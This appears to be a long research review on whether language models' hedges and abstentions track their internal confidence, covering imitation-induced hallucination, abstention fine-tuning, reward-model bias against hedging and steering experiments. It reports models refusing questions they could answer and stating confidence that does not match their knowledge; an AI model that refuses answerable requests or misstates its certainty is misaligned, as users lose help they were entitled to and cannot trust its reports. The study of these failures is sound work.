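A faithfulness test doesn't measure whether answers are true, so the bridge model would get a perfect score for stating its copied error, 1913, without hedging. That is the right result for a test of honesty, provided that the samples capture all the doubt the model has. Liang and colleagues give an example in which they may not. The sampled answers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. An unhedged answer would be faithful to the samples but express more confidence than the hidden state suggests. A single example from such a small model can't show how common this is.

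Excluding abstentions causes a different problem. Yona and colleagues leave out questions that the model declines, since there is no claim to score. This excluded about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt and 10% under the prompt that told the model to hedge. If the model declined the questions it was least sure of, the hedging results omit some of the hardest cases, including those where "I don't know" may have been the most faithful reply.

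Refusals also distort the re-sampling. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that avoids the question counts as "no contradiction". Suppose the bridge model answered 1931 in 12 samples and declined to answer in the other eight. Its intrinsic confidence would be 1.0, and an unhedged "1931" would look perfectly faithful despite the 40% refusal rate. Reporting that rate would expose the problem.

The judge also makes mistakes. Gani and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88 for short answers with hedges but 0.63 for longer passages. On the longer passages, its mean squared error was 0.038, or a typical error of about 0.19. A score of 0.78 means an average gap of 0.22, so judging errors could account for much of what looks like unfaithful wording. Because the score uses the absolute size of each gap, these errors don't cancel out,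 and even a perfectly faithful model would score well below 1.

A judge can also make errors because of mistakes in its instructions. Gani and colleagues give their judge an example sentence saying there is "little chance" that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film, with a rating of 0.129. That rating suits the phrase "little chance" on its own, but the whole sentence expresses near certainty that the novelist was the director.

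In long answers, averaging can hide a large mismatch at an important step. Suppose a chain of reasoning has 20 steps. In 19 of them, the confidence expressed in the wording differs from the model's confidence by 0.05, and in the step that settles the answer it differs by 0.9. The average gap is about 0.09, so the chain scores 0.91. To save computing time, Gani and colleagues re-sample at most 20 steps of each chain, always including the first and last. They show that this hardly changes the averages for a whole dataset, but in a chain of more than 20 steps, the step that settles the answer may be left out.

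### Changing the signal

The tests so far check whether wording and confidence vary together, but something else could be driving both. Suppose a model never hedges about famous bridges and always hedges about obscure ones. Its samples agree completely for half the famous bridges, and agreement is 0.8 for the other half. For the obscure bridges, agreement is 0.6 for half and 0.4 for the rest. If there are equally many famous and obscure bridges, the correlation between plain wording and agreement is 0.89. Yet among the obscure bridges alone, wording and agreement are unrelated, so the hedges don't help a user find the dates the model is least sure of. The model may only have learned to use cautious language about obscure subjects.

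Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing questions of similar difficulty, or by using other models' confidence on the same questions as a control. But they can match questions only on features they thought to measure, so Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence as mostly correlational.

An intervention keeps the question the same and changes the signal inside the model. For the river bridge, researchers would first find an activation pattern that correlates with agreement among the model's sampled answers. They would then weaken that pattern while the model answers, and re-sample to confirm that agreement had fallen, say from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model now writes "I'm really not sure" instead of "I lean towards 1931", the bridge's obscurity can't explain the change, because the question is the same.

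Re-sampling is essential because a pattern that goes with confidence may partly control the hedging itself. Weakening it could then add "I'm not sure" while the model kept giving the same dates. Without re-sampling, the researchers would mistake this change in style for honesty. They should also make a change of the same size in a random direction, to check whether any disturbance makes the model sound hesitant. If the wording doesn't change when agreement among the answers falls, it doesn't depend on that signal, though it could still depend on another, such as the one RCC detects.

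A simpler experiment changes something that ought not to matter. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the task. All three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with their probabilities. Asking the models to make their ratings reflect their internal probabilities brought no significant improvement. Stated confidence therefore responded to the tone of the prompt, but it may also have responded to the models' internal confidence. Only changing that internal confidence could settle the question, and this requires access that outsiders don't have for GPT-5 or Gemini.

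## What happens when a model learns someone else's "I don't know"

A model's wording may not match its confidence when it learned to say "I don't know" from someone with different knowledge. A model trained by behaviour cloning answers the questions that the person it imitates would have answered and abstains on the rest. That person decided by searching their own memory, which the model doesn't have. Leo Gao made this argument about GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2021. It applies even if every annotator is careful and honest.

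In the bridge example, nine in ten locals know the year, and the model assigns the three candidate years probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If locals who know the year state it without a hedge, the model's best prediction of what a randomly chosen local will write is as follows:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "They built it in 1931." | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| "They built it in 1928." | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 |
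| "They built it in 1934." | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| "I don't know." | 0.10 |

When the model generates a reply from these probabilities, it usually picks a year and states it as flatly as someone who remembers the opening ceremony. In general, if $h$ is what the person knows and $x$ is what they write, the model learns

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then writing what a person who had seen $h$ would write. Training doesn't correct this behavior, because the distribution is the best available prediction of the person's words.

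Gao also described the reverse case, where the model knows more than the person and learns to hold back what it knows. He thought this was less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. The mismatch can also involve skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator as rarely as they do, which is not often enough for the model. Developers could in principle put everything the person knows into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model will guess it without any warning.

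### A worked case

Suppose an annotator knows the answers to 80% of questions and the model knows 50%, and whether one knows an answer is independent of whether the other does. If the model imitates the annotator perfectly, it answers exactly the questions the annotator would answer.

| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator knows, so the model answers | 40% right answers | 40% inventions |
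| Annotator doesn't know, so the model abstains | 10% needless abstentions | 10% proper abstentions |

The model makes up half of its answers, and half of its abstentions are on questions it could have answered. Its "I don't know" therefore carries no information about whether it knows the answer. The totals would be the same if the model couldn't tell which questions the annotator knew the answers to and abstained on a random fifth of all the questions.

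In reality, people and models both tend to know famous facts, so their knowledge overlaps more than this. Let $a$ be the share of questions the annotator knows, $m$ the share the model knows, and $o$ the share they both know. The model then correctly answers a share $o$ of the questions, invents answers to $a-o$, abstains needlessly on $m-o$, and abstains properly on the rest.

| Case | Right | Invented | Needless abstention | Proper abstention |
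|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator knows everything the model knows | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Their knowledge is unrelated | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Their knowledge overlaps as little as possible | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Unrelated, but the annotator knows 50% and the model 80% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| The labels mark the model's own gaps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Even with the greatest possible overlap, the model invents answers to 30% of questions, because the annotator knows the answers to that many more questions than the model does. The fourth row becomes more relevant as models come to know more than the people who write their training data. Imitation should then lead models to invent fewer answers and to say "I don't know" more often when they do know.

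### How the argument reached chatbots

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to ChatGPT in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts from pretraining. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, teaches the model how to use the graph. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, an example that gives the genre teaches the model to answer correctly. But if an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, *Solo*, isn't in the graph, the correct label teaches the model to make up answers when it lacks the facts. Annotators can't avoid this because they can't see which facts the graph contains.

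Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the same argument and limited it to questions that the model has to answer from memory. Imitation works well when a user supplies a text and asks for a summary, because the text contains what the model needs. When a user asks for a story, the model is supposed to invent things. If a model is trained on a question whose answer it doesn't know, it may just memorize that one answer, which does no harm. But developers want it to generalize from its examples, and in this case it learns to give answers even when it doesn't know them.

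The same problem arises when the demonstrator is another model. In 2023, many developers trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca project. Schulman predicted that these models would hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might learn to abstain wherever ChatGPT had abstained, even on questions they could answer.

Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model how to express doubt or admit an error, but not when to do so. Goldberg noted that if a model never says "I don't know", the scorer has no abstentions to reward, so developers would first have to train it to imitate some. With either method, the model might learn to abstain too often.

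### What unfamiliar examples teach

In 2023 this was still mostly an argument. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific version in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a model has learned nothing in pretraining that connects a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training penalty by learning what kind of reply such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". This guess depends only on the labels of the unfamiliar examples, and they expected the model to fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

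They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half the unfamiliar questions were labelled B and half were labelled C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards an equal split between B and C.

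They then used TriviaQA and measured a question's unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers the original model got wrong. One training set gave the true answer to every question. A second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". A third had as many "I don't know" labels, but their placement didn't depend on what the model knew. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set gave more wrong answers, while the model trained on the second abstained more often. The model trained on the third abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

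Of these models, the third is closest to the worked case with unrelated knowledge. It had plenty of practice at saying "I don't know", but that practice didn't teach it to say so on the questions it couldn't answer. This supports Schulman's point that examples of doubt teach a model how to express doubt but not when, unless the examples match the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects what it already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten sets of example questions, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

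The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, so they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and got worse at other questions. When every training example was unknown, its accuracy on facts it had previously known well fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. Training on unknown facts about where places are could also increase errors on who founded a company, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds.

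They also took a training set of half known and half unknown facts and replaced the labels on the unknown ones with "I don't know". These are the results after 50 passes, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Label on the unknown half | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Relabelling removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also reduced the number of right answers by about four per hundred questions. The training questions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from labelling them according to what this model knew.

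### Training on another model's gaps

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether it matters whose knowledge gaps the training labels mark. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to each TriviaQA training question. If all ten were right, the training example used one of those answers. Otherwise it used a set sentence saying the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They called the result model-specific abstention data. They then built two more sets the same way from the answers of Mistral and Baichuan 2, two models of similar size, and trained Llama on each.

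A reply counted as truthful if it was right, or if it declined a question that Llama had got wrong at least once in ten tries. Llama was truthful on 74.75% of test questions when trained on its own data, 69% when trained on Mistral's, and 62% when trained on Baichuan's.

| Source of the labels | Right answers | Proper refusals | Needless refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
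| Mistral | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

Training on other models' labels reduced Llama's wrong answers but increased its needless refusals. Llama could reliably answer about 45% of the test questions. It refused 43% of those after training on its own labels, 61% after training on Mistral's and 81% after training on Baichuan's.

Both borrowed sets contained many more "I don't know" labels, and Cheng and colleagues think this made Llama readier to refuse. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of marking the wrong questions from the effect of marking too many. Kang and colleagues' third training set is better evidence because it kept the number of abstentions the same and changed only which questions received them.

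The truthfulness score also gives a lot of credit for refusals. Under the strict ten-out-of-ten rule, 55% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have scored 55%. On Natural Questions, where Llama knew less, it would have scored 75%, higher than the best trained model's 72%. Cheng and colleagues reduced the needless refusals on TriviaQA by also training the model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. One such method raised the share of right answers from 29% to 39% and the truthfulness score to 78%.

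These results show a mismatch between models, but the original argument was about people, and Cheng, Kang, Gekhman and their colleagues never trained a model on a record of what people knew. A direct test would be inexpensive by current standards. People would answer trivia questions from memory or say that they didn't know. Researchers would then train one copy of a model on those replies and another on labels marking what the model itself didn't know, with the same number of abstentions in each set. Based on the worked case, the first copy should invent more answers wherever the people knew more than the model.

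### Questions that nobody can answer

Annotators can still write good examples of abstention without knowing which questions a particular model can answer, if they choose questions that nobody could answer. "How many bridges will the town have in 2090?" is about the future, "What year did they build it?" doesn't identify the structure, and "Which is the town's loveliest bridge?" is a matter of taste. Annotators can see this from the question alone, and the label works equally well for weak and strong models.

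Several collections contain such questions. SelfAware (2023) tests whether models recognize unanswerable questions, and found them well behind people. CoCoNot (2024) lists situations that call for abstaining and uses a model to generate examples of each. AbstentionBench (2025) combines many existing sets, including questions that leave out necessary context. Even recognizing an abstention takes some judgement. Three of the benchmark's creators labelled 300 replies as full abstentions, partial ones or none, and had to discuss the cases where they disagreed.

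These collections teach a model to express doubt about certain kinds of question. That is appropriate for predictions, questions with missing context and matters of taste, though a label such as "nobody has proved this" can go out of date. It doesn't help a model recognize gaps in its own knowledge. The question "What year did the town build its river bridge?" has an answer in the archive, and nothing in its wording shows that a particular model doesn't know it.

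Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that these are separate skills. They tested Llama on questions about invented entities, which researchers had created by altering the attributes of real ones. With only an instruction to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, Llama declined 92% of these questions. With the same instruction on TriviaQA, it declined only about 54% of the questions it couldn't reliably answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the TriviaQA group includes questions that Llama usually got right. Even so, a high score on unanswerable questions doesn't show that a model will abstain where its own knowledge runs out.

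### Abstaining because the option is there

A model can also learn to abstain in response to a prompt's format alone. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems that ask whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. All the problems in the main test had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell by 20 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

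The word hardly mattered, since the models abstained about as often when "Triangular" or "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown". One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing, which the researchers treat as proof that the models could have answered. But a model that knew the answer to a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would also get about 66%. On that reading, much of the abstention reflected real uncertainty, and about a third of it was an artifact. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence that they could have answered some of the problems, because it had already reached the correct conclusion in about 41% of the abstentions.

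When asked why they had abstained, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the problem had no determinable answer, not that they had failed to find one. One would expect this mistake from a model that had mostly learned to associate doubt with kinds of question. Ling and colleagues suggest a similar cause, which is that training examples of abstention look the same whether the problem is unanswerable or just too hard, so the model learns the same thing from both.

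The effect is weaker in larger models. Among the smaller models in Google's Gemma 4 family, those with instruction training chose "Unknown" much more often than those without it. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, most of that difference disappeared. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so they weren't picking it blindly.

### Two objections to the argument

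Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections in the comments. The first was based on OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the version trained only by imitation made things up less often than both the base model and the versions that also had reinforcement learning. If imitation teaches models to make things up, the imitation-only version should have done so more often than the others. Another reader replied that its advantage over the reinforcement learning versions appeared only in the largest model.

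The stronger reply is that OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where making things up means adding something that isn't in the text. Goldberg had exempted such tasks because the annotator and the model have the same information. InstructGPT's result shows that imitation can reduce invention under that condition, but it is little evidence about questions the model has to answer from memory.

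The other objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also changes what it knows. If an example teaches the model that the film is called *Solo*, it will know the title next time, and it hasn't learned to make anything up. There is now good evidence that models can learn facts this way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned roughly 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had already known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%.

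Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether this loss came from a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught the model that made-up places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model had no prior knowledge of either, so a general habit of answering ungrounded questions should have done equal damage in both cases. After learning a million new facts, the model lost 39 percentage points of accuracy on real places when the made-up names were realistic, but at most four when they were codes. The damage seems to come from interference between similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards putting Milan there too.

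This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' reading of their result, since interference could explain at least some of the lost knowledge. It doesn't refute the imitation argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. The 40% of inventions in the worked case are answers to questions the model never knew how to answer, which their experiment doesn't measure. Their remedy is a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model. It cuts the loss of known facts from about 15 points to two while the model still learns the new ones, but it doesn't teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer.

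The objection is also right about only part of the problem. A model can learn the 8,000 facts in its training set, but its users will ask about other facts.

### Labels from the model itself

When training labels mark gaps in someone else's knowledge, the obvious remedy is to mark the model's own gaps instead. R-Tuning, an early method of this kind, has the model answer each training question and adds an expression of doubt to the ones it gets wrong. But a single answer is a noisy test. A model that is equally likely to give the right year or a wrong one will get a date right half the time, and the question will then count as known. Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule almost never makes that mistake, but it counts a question as unknown even when the model answers it correctly nine times out of ten.

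*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses a graded score instead. The method samples five answers to each question from Llama 3.2-3B and weights the training example by how many are right, from one sixth for none to full weight for all five. An "I don't know" marker follows the answer only if all five samples were wrong. The table compares the method with R-Tuning on three sets of questions. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

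| Questions | Right answers marked, R-Tuning | Right answers marked, graded method | Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | Wrong answers marked, graded method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The graded method is much less likely to cast doubt on a right answer, but it also leaves many more wrong answers unmarked. On SciQ, nearly four in five wrong answers carried no warning. Part of the gain therefore comes from using the marker less often, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much an unmarked error harms the user. The marker is more informative when it does appear, since 78% of marked SciQ answers were wrong, compared with 48% under R-Tuning.

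In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) leave out the noisy cases. They train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model will answer correctly, and keep only the quarter of the training questions on which the probe is most confident. On TriviaQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 77.1 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining well, compared with 74.4 with R-Tuning. The gain for Qwen3-8B was about the same. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, Llama's score rose from 25.4 to about 31 and Qwen's only from 21.0 to about 22, so neither model reliably identified the limits of its knowledge there.

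All of these methods need an answer key to create the labels or train the probe. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) avoid this by sampling ten answers to each question and training the model to abstain if their semantic entropy is above a threshold. Because semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, it also works when the model replies in full sentences. In such replies, hallucination fell by up to 30% compared with R-Tuning and a version of R-Tuning based on the entropy of the exact wording. For short answers, the reduction was at most 9%.

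Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use a signal that takes even less computation, the average log probability of the words in a single answer. They rank the training questions by this average and teach the model to say "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked ones. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found no detectable difference in error rates between training this way and training with labels from an answer key. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% of the answers it gave were wrong with the log-probability signal and 14.9% with the key, compared with 44.5% before training. The test had 700 questions and the models declined most of them, so a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

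The models became more accurate, but they also answered fewer questions. After training with the free signal, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the questions, and Qwen3-4B answered 9%. Out of every 100 questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from about 45 to 6, but its right answers also fell, from about 56 to 32. Developers can choose a less cautious threshold, but the models will then make more errors.

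A label based on the model's own probabilities and one based on an answer key disagree most when the model is confidently wrong. If the model wrongly answers 1913 for the bridge in all 20 samples, a correct key labels the question "I don't know". Semantic entropy is zero because the samples all agree, so Tjandra and colleagues' method would train the model to answer 1913. Asaria and colleagues name such errors as the main limitation of their own method. Using a key brings the label closer to the model's record of right and wrong answers but makes it less faithful to the model's own state.

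Both kinds of label describe the model as it was before the training that uses them. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines known and unknown questions by what the initial model answered correctly, and An and colleagues score their models the same way. But as Kaplan and colleagues found, fine-tuning can add some facts and damage others. If the developers later teach the bridge model the town's history, its old "I don't know" labels will mark questions it can now answer. Reusing those labels would again train a model on someone else's gaps, in this case its earlier version's.

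## Whether models copy hedging as a style

A model can also learn to hedge from the way people write, without learning what their hedges indicate. Local historians qualify almost every date, while tourist brochures qualify none. A model that had learned only how such texts sound would hedge dates when writing like a historian and state them flatly when writing a brochure, regardless of what it knew about the dates.

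If models copy hedging as a style, their hedges should therefore vary with genre, audience and graders' taste even when their knowledge stays the same. If hedges report the model's own state, they should change only with its knowledge. Suppose the developers ask for the bridge's date for a pub quiz, a history journal and a letter to the mayor, and 12 of 20 samples give 1931 each time. A model that reports its state would express about the same doubt in all three. A model that copies might write "1931" for the quiz, "probably 1931" for the journal and "I believe it may have been 1931" for the mayor.

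The developers have to re-sample answers in each setting, because a new setting can change the answers as well as the wording. Evidence that the setting affects hedging shows that models copy, but their hedges can also depend on what they know, as people's do.

### What graders reward

OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank the answers used to train InstructGPT and its reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result was impossible to predict accurately and listed complications such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may therefore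 have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They didn't test this by giving contractors different instructions and training a second model.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found the opposite pressure, against hedging. They had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score just the first words of replies, such as "I think it's", to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that strengthened the claim scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

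The preference data behind that reward model showed a much weaker bias against hedging than the model did. In its four training datasets, one of them synthetic, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each comparison pairs a chosen text with a rejected one, so a text with a hedge was the rejected one about 53% of the time. Developers usually train reward models so that a score gap of $d$ predicts a preference of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for the higher-scoring text. On that scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

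The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the reward model was scoring replies that stopped before giving an answer, which its training data would rarely have contained. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard preference training magnifies subtle quirks in the data, so training can enlarge even a slight preference.

The findings about InstructGPT and the OpenAssistant model are compatible, for reasons that don't involve what the models know. A reward model learns the preferences of particular graders following particular instructions. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility, while the OpenAssistant model's data came from several separate projects. The hedges also differed. InstructGPT's reply about the pumpkin is a long paragraph that looks thorough, and graders could easily like that while disliking a short "I'm not sure, maybe it's...". Such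 a preference might also explain why text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained on human preferences, used more strengthening phrases than hedges on the multiple-choice questions from Zhou and colleagues.

Newer reward models still penalize hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the top model in a standard ranking. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

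Fein and colleagues then found the pattern in each reward model's activations that distinguished hedged from plain wording, and removed it. This reduced the bias in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. Afterwards, each model scored plain wording higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it couldn't. The reward models evidently had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but their general bias against hedges had outweighed it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how such biases carry over to language models trained on these models' scores.

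Using language models as graders doesn't solve the problem. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assessed hedged and confident versions of job interviews with the same technical content. It judged that only two of the 11 hedged interviews showed even a basic grasp of the subject.

A model's hedges can still be informative even if graders' taste changes how often it hedges. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to say how certain they were when answering four-option multiple-choice questions. The models were right in 53% of the answers in which they expressed confidence and 32% of those they hedged. Copying graders' taste wouldn't produce that gap by itself, though the models may have learned which kinds of question usually call for a hedge.

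### The same questions in different settings

Ulmer and colleagues varied the audience by asking six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different social roles. The roles included an employee trying to impress a boss and a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. With no role, most models expressed confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

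The roles also changed how well the wording matched the answers. Ulmer and colleagues measured this with Yule's Y. Let $n_{+R}$ and $n_{+W}$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers with strengthening phrases, and $n_{-R}$ and $n_{-W}$ the numbers with hedges. Then

$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{n_{+R}\,n_{-W}}-\sqrt{n_{+W}\,n_{-R}}}{\sqrt{n_{+R}\,n_{-W}}+\sqrt{n_{+W}\,n_{-R}}}.$$

The score is 1 if a model strengthens only right answers and hedges only wrong ones, 0 if its wording is unrelated to correctness, and −1 if it does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues' figures of 53% and 32% would give about 0.22. Ulmer and colleagues found scores ranging from perfect use to an inverse relationship across models and roles. Some of the extreme scores may come from small counts, since a model that never hedges a right answer scores 1 even if it hedged only once.

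These results fit well with the idea that models copy hedging as a style, because the questions were identical across roles. But telling a model to impress its boss is asking it to play a part, and this may change its answers as well as its hedging. To rule out a change in the answers, researchers would have to compare re-sampled answers across the roles.

Ulmer and colleagues also looked for genre habits by counting hedges, strengthening phrases and percentages in news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers. The number 100 was especially common in news, where people often say they are "100%" certain, and 50 was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They then compared how often the most frequent phrases appeared in these texts and in models' answers to questions from different academic subjects.

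The rank correlations, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of phrases that come in the same order in both lists minus the share that come in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, about 67% to 77% of pairs were therefore in the same order. For percentages, the correlations were weaker, at 0.06 to 0.47.

Ulmer and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the models had trained on these texts. A more basic problem is that even a model whose hedges all reflected its own state would show a positive correlation, because "could" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English text. It would be stronger evidence of copying if a model's answers about law resembled legal writing more than they resembled Reddit comments.

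In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) avoided the problem of unknown training data by using models whose training data is public. Their method has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is right.
2. A search finds ten training texts that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply to it.
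3. The researchers estimate each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with how training on the model's own reply would.
4. They compare each text about the topic with each text about confidence, and divide the number of wins for the topic texts by the number for the confidence texts.

Topic texts won about 44% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B (a ratio of 0.78), 59% for OLMo2-7B (1.42) and 54% for the older OLMo-7B (1.16). Xia and colleagues suggest that the largest model may be imitating the language of confidence. But the ratios hardly changed when they left the stated probability out of the calculation (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the method mostly measures what influenced the rest of the exchange, not the confidence. Models can also learn style from topic texts, such as a historian's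 use of "we believe".

Some changes of setting also change the evidence a model has. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common when GPT searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60% less common in Google's AI Overviews. This may be partly because search summaries are written in a more assertive style, but a model that has just looked up the answer also has less reason for doubt.

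A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the wording of the request for confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 trivia questions and models from two families. Rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8 for accepting an answer, these shifts would reverse 4% to 9% of the decisions.

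The stated figures still distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. When answers were ranked by agreement with three further samples instead, the rates were only 77% and 79%. These estimates are rough, since the models made only nine and eight errors. But all the questions were short trivia questions in the same setting, so it's hard to see how a model could separate right answers from wrong ones this well by copying a tone of voice.

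### A direction for expressed doubt

A layer's activations for a token are a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers can treat them as a point in space and look for a direction associated with a particular behaviour. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction associated with wording that expresses doubt, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

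They had a larger model score how doubtful each answer sounded, then selected the questions with the most doubtful answers, $U$, and the least doubtful, $C$. Writing $h(x)$ for a layer's activations at the last token of question $x$, they took the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}h(x)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}h(x).$$

Ji and colleagues scaled $r$ to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was answering. Positive multiples made the answers sound more doubtful, and negative ones made them sound more certain. A direction found with TriviaQA had the same effect on Natural Questions and PopQA, so it controls expressed doubt fairly generally in these models. To see whether expressed doubt followed the models' own uncertainty, they compared how doubtful the answers sounded with their semantic entropy.

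| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, correlation | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals | 5.4% | 9.1% | 42.8% |
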